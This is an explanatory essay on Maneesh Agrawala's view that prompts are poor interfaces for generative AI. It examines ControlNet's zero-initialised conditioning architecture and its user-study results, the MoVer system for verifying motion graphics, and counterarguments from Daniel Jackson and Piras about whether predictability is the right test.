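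Suppose the refrigerator produces 100 units of cooling, of which 75 go to the freezer and 25 to the fresh food. Someone who wants a colder freezer turns up the freezer dial, which raises the total to 120. The freezer now gets 90, but the fresh food gets 30 and the lettuce freezes. The temperatures take about a day to settle, so the person has to wait that long to see whether each adjustment worked.

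Prompts leave people guessing in the same way, although each guess takes much less time. Agrawala's slides for his November 2023 talk, *Designing Generative AI for Iteration*, include his own attempts to make a picture of Stanford's Memorial Church. He began with "stanford memorial church with neon signage in the style of bladerunner". By the eighth prompt he had added night, rain, palm trees and food stalls. By the seventeenth he had replaced *Blade Runner* with downtown Tokyo, and by the twenty-first he had brought *Blade Runner* back.

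Agrawala thinks all good creative work needs repeated attempts, but he objects to trial and error, which he contrasts with refinement. A painter who darkens a shadow can expect the rest of the painting to stay the same, but someone who changes three words of a prompt may get a different picture. He wants tools to support refinement by offering "rapid, reversible, incremental actions". A tool can make an action incremental, he suggests, by keeping part of the picture's structure fixed while something else changes, or by breaking the job into simpler steps.

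### Why people are easier to work with

A human illustrator is also a black box, because an author can't see how the illustrator thinks or predict the drawing exactly. Unpredictability therefore can't be the whole problem with generative AI.

Agrawala answers that people have common ground, the shared meanings and earlier exchanges that let them understand each other. An illustrator who has read the book knows roughly what its author means by "a gloomy house". If the request is unclear, the illustrator can ask a question or show a rough sketch. If they still misunderstand each other, they can usually work out where they went wrong and fix it. In the abstract of a later talk with the same title as the essay, Agrawala (2025) partly blamed the ambiguity of natural language and the lack of shared meanings between people and AI models.

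This answer weakens the essay's main claim. If authors can work well with illustrators whose drawings they can't predict, a good interface doesn't always need to be predictable. It may be enough for mistakes to be easy to notice and fix. But in his 2025 abstract, Agrawala still says that black boxes will always be terrible interfaces until users can predict how the input will affect the output.

Agrawala and four co-authors then examined what makes prompts hard to write. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) starts from two older ideas in HCI. The "gulf of execution" is the distance between what people want and the actions a system offers them, and the "gulf of evaluation" is the difficulty of making sense of the result. Language models narrow the first gulf because people can type what they want, but this assumes they already know what they want and how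 to put it.

The paper calls the remaining difficulty the "gulf of envisioning" and divides it into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing what task to set so that the model can do it.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to tell the model to do the task.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what output to expect.

In the paper's example, someone asks for "a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and likes golf, and that the toast should be funny and last about five minutes. The user knew all this but didn't foresee that the model would need it. The user can correct the toast afterwards, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that this can become a slow guessing game, and that people tend to fixate on the first example they see. Their argument is theoretical and builds on earlier research about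 how people plan and write. It is a reason to doubt that correction is always enough, because someone fixated on a mediocre draft may not notice that it needs correcting.

### ControlNet

Some visual details, such as the angle of each of a dancer's arms, are hard to specify in words. ControlNet lets the user also supply a picture, called a conditioning image, that shows the layout directly. This image can be a scribble, a stick figure in the right pose, a map of edges, or a depth map, which shows how far away each part of the scene is.

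ControlNet works with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Diffusion models make an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They learn to do this by predicting the noise that their developers have added to real images.

Teaching Stable Diffusion about poses by training the whole model further on pairs of poses and pictures could make it memorize those pairs and forget much of what it had learned, because there are so few of them. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) notes that the largest collections for tasks like this usually have about 100,000 examples, 50,000 times fewer than the collection used for Stable Diffusion.

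ControlNet therefore freezes the original model, so that training can't change it, and trains a copy of part of it. Stable Diffusion has 25 blocks of layers. ControlNet copies the first 13, which turn the noisy image into a compact description, and adds the copy's results to the frozen model's own. For one block, the calculation is

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *Z*₂(*F*′(*x* + *Z*₁(*c*)))

Here *x* is the block's input, *F* is the frozen block, *F*′ is the trainable copy and *c* is the conditioning image, which a small network has shrunk to the right size. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At first, *Z*₂ outputs zero, so *y* equals *F*(*x*) and the model works exactly as it did before the copy was added. Random starting weights, which are the usual choice, would add noise to a model that already works.

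A layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. Suppose the copy outputs 2 and the connection's weight is 0, so the copy contributes 0. Raising the weight to 0.01 would raise the contribution to 0.02, and the training procedure can calculate whether that would improve the prediction. *Z*₂ changes first, and the copy and *Z*₁ start to learn once *Z*₂'s weights are no longer zero, because changes to them then affect the result.

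During training, Zhang and colleagues blanked out half of the prompts at random. This pushed ControlNet to recognize objects from the conditioning image instead of relying on the words. At first it produced good pictures that ignored the conditioning image, then it abruptly began to follow it, usually within 10,000 training steps.

The researchers gave 20 new hand-drawn sketches to five systems and asked 12 people to rank the resulting pictures from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One of the systems, ControlNet-lite, is a simplified version of ControlNet that replaces each copied block with a single layer.

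| System | Image quality | Match to sketch |
|---|---|---|
| PITI | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, default | 3.21 | 2.31 |
| Sketch-Guided Diffusion, stronger guidance | 2.52 | 3.28 |
| ControlNet-lite | 3.93 | 4.09 |
| ControlNet | 4.22 | 4.28 |

With Sketch-Guided Diffusion, users had to give up quality to get a closer match. ControlNet did better on both. Its lead over ControlNet-lite, a cut-down version, was small in this comparison, but ControlNet-lite failed when the prompt was missing or vague. A version with random starting weights instead of zeros also failed in those cases, which suggests that the zeros protect what the copy inherits from the original.

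Another test used maps that label each region of a scene, such as sky or road. A recognition program labeled the regions in the generated pictures, and the researchers measured how much these overlapped with the requested ones. ControlNet scored 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best earlier system scored 0.31. Real photographs scored only 0.58 because the recognition program makes mistakes. ControlNet therefore followed layouts better than the earlier systems, but still far from exactly.

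Training a ControlNet also took relatively little data and computing power. Zhang and colleagues trained one for depth maps in five days on one consumer graphics card, using 200,000 examples. Stability AI's depth model had used more than 12 million images and thousands of hours on a cluster of graphics processors. After practicing on examples from both, 12 people could tell which system had made a picture only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

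These tests didn't measure whether people could predict a picture before seeing it, or how many attempts they needed to get the one they wanted. They are good evidence that ControlNet follows drawings, but only indirect evidence for the kind of control Agrawala calls for in his essay. Still, someone who draws an arm on the left will probably be less surprised by where the arm appears. They can also keep the same drawing while changing the prompt, which is why Agrawala presents ControlNet in his slides as a way to make incremental changes.

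Agrawala's group has since worked on other kinds of control. *Block and Detail* (Sarukkai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) lets users mark some strokes as rough and others as exact. Novice viewers preferred the resulting images to those of a standard ControlNet for scribbles in 84% of pairs. *CubePart* (Zhu, Deng and Navarro, 2026), a collaboration with Roblox, generates each part on a user's list as a separate, complete 3D shape that a game can animate. *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) presents FramePack, which is more about length than control. It compresses older frames more heavily, so that the model's memory of a video stays within a fixed size however long the video gets.

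### MoVer

ControlNet gives users a better way to tell a model what they want. MoVer helps them check the result. It is a small formal language for describing motion graphics, which are animations of shapes and text, and it comes with a program that tests whether an animation fits a description.

Ma and Agrawala (2025), in *MoVer*, based the language on psychological research into how people describe motion, much as Agrawala had used research on routes for LineDrive. People break a complicated movement into simple ones, and they say "after the triangle turns" more readily than "at second 5". A MoVer description can therefore state what moves, how, in which direction, how far, around what point, for how long and where it ends up. It can also state how two objects or two motions relate to each other. For example, the description of a black square that moves up by 100 pixels says that some motion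 *m* exists for which all of these are true:

- *m* is a change of position.
- The direction of *m* is up.
- The distance is 100 pixels.
- The object that moves is black and square.

The user writes an ordinary prompt. A language model turns it into code for the animation and, separately, into a MoVer description. The checking program goes through the animation frame by frame and reports which statements are true. If any are false, the system sends the report to the language model, which revises the animation and tries again.

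In one example, the letter Y had to move until it touched the left side of an E, and then an S had to move until it touched the right side. In the first version, the Y reached the E at frame 80 but kept going until frame 120, and the checker reported that the motion ended in the wrong place. The second version fixed this, but both letters moved at the same time. In the third, the Y moved in frames 1 to 60 and the S in frames 61 to 120, and every statement was true.

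Ma and Agrawala tested the system on 5,600 prompts, which they made from templates with the help of a language model. They allowed up to 49 revisions of each animation.

| What the prompt specified | Correct at once | Correct after revision | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single motion | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| Position relative to another object | 37.9% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| Timing relative to another motion | 88.5% | 11.2% | 0.3% |
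| Both position and timing | 35.6% | 53.4% | 11.0% |
| All prompts | 58.8% | 34.8% | 6.4% |

Checking helped most with relative positions, where the language model often failed to account for an object's width or height. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Current models would probably get more animations right on the first try, so the gain from checking is a more useful result than the first-try success rate.

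These figures assume that the MoVer description is correct. In normal use a language model writes it, and for 4.9% of prompts its description differed from the correct one. The system checked the animations for those prompts against the wrong descriptions and reported success for 75% of them, or about 3.6% of all prompts. Some of the differences may have been harmless, because Ma and Agrawala counted any difference in wording as an error, but users would have no warning about the others.

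A correct description can also miss what the user meant. Someone in the laboratory asked for a blue square to rotate until it met a black one, expecting it to swing around in an arc. The square spun around its own center while sliding in a straight line, and the animation passed the check. The report helped the user see that the prompt was ambiguous and write a clearer one. This resembles the way human collaborators repair misunderstandings, which Agrawala values, although here the user had to find the misunderstanding.

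MoVer doesn't make the language model more predictable. It still works by trial and error, but the computer makes most of the attempts. It also needs prompts that describe simple motions. "Make the rectangle dance" wouldn't work, because nobody has defined dancing in terms of directions and distances.

### Is prediction the right test?

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks Norman misidentified the refrigerator's main fault. On his website, Essence of Software, he argues that it was the unsuitable controls rather than the false conceptual model. Labeling the dials "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would make the model true, but he thinks it would not help at all.

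This goes slightly too far. In the example above, someone who wants to raise the freezer from 75 to 90 and keep the fresh food at 25 has to set the total to 115 and the freezer's share to about 78%. With accurate labels, they would at least know to adjust both dials. But Jackson is right that the refrigerator would still be a nuisance, and that two independent temperature controls would be much better.

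Jackson was answering Norman, but his objection applies to prompts too. A user might learn to predict perfectly that a certain prompt will produce the wrong pose and still find no prompt that produces the right one. ControlNet fits Jackson's diagnosis better than Agrawala's, because it adds a control that suits the job while leaving Stable Diffusion as much of a black box as before.

Other researchers share Agrawala's dislike of prompts. An opinion article in Communications of the ACM argues that prompting is a poor interface for generative AI and that developers should phase it out as quickly as possible. In *The Bitter Layout*, a talk at a conference for AI engineers, Piras (2025) offers an explanation for why people still use chat. A specialized interface is easier to use for a task its designers understand well, but they may have to redesign it when the technology changes. A text box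 works with whatever the next model can do. As long as better models matter more to users than better controls, companies have good reason to keep the text box.

Piras doesn't contradict Agrawala, because a terrible interface can still be worth keeping, and Piras isn't convinced that chat is the best interface in the long run. But he identifies a drawback of tools like ControlNet. Users can attach a trained ControlNet to other versions of Stable Diffusion that have the same structure, but a model with a different structure needs a new ControlNet. MoVer mostly avoids this problem because it checks the finished animation, whichever model wrote the code.

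Chat has also improved since the essay. Since 2025, the image generators in ChatGPT and Gemini have let people revise a picture over several turns. Users can change the roof and keep the house, or upload a sketch as a guide, which was much of ControlNet's purpose. This is roughly what Piras would expect. People still use a text box, and the model behind it now does what the specialized tool did, though without ControlNet's separate, reusable control for layout.

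By late 2026, such models largely meet Agrawala's demands for refinement. Users can revise a picture quickly and go back to an earlier version. Revisions are also more incremental than a new prompt was in 2023, though the model may still change something the user wanted to keep. But users still can't predict how a model will interpret "gloomy", or how much of the picture a small request will change. Cohoon (2026), writing in August about AI tools for scientists, still described trial and error with prompts as exhausting and inefficient.

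Agrawala was still critical of generative AI in March 2026. "While the models seem amazing, they are terrible collaborators", he said in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scholars Train Generative AI To Be Better Creative Collaborators* (2026). He complained that someone who asks for a suburban single-family home gets a modern duplex. This is a weak example, because a human illustrator might also draw the wrong house the first time. The second drawing matters more, and a model that can edit its own picture now has a fair chance of getting it right.

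His stronger point in the article is that original work involves constant choices, and that people and models need shared concepts to discuss them. He co-leads a project on this problem, funded by a Hoffman-Yee grant from Stanford HAI. The team, which includes the psychologist Judith Fan, has studied the chat logs and sketches of people doing creative tasks together to see how they come to understand each other. It is also building tools that turn a prompt into readable, editable code for a 3D scene. The team is working with Roblox to let players generate objects within a game's rules, so that nobody can make a weapon in a nonviolent game.

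"Terrible" now seems too harsh for models that can correct a picture while keeping most of it. But users of current models still do most of the work of fixing mistakes, since they have to notice each one, guess which words caused it and find better ones. A good illustrator would often ask what they wanted before drawing.
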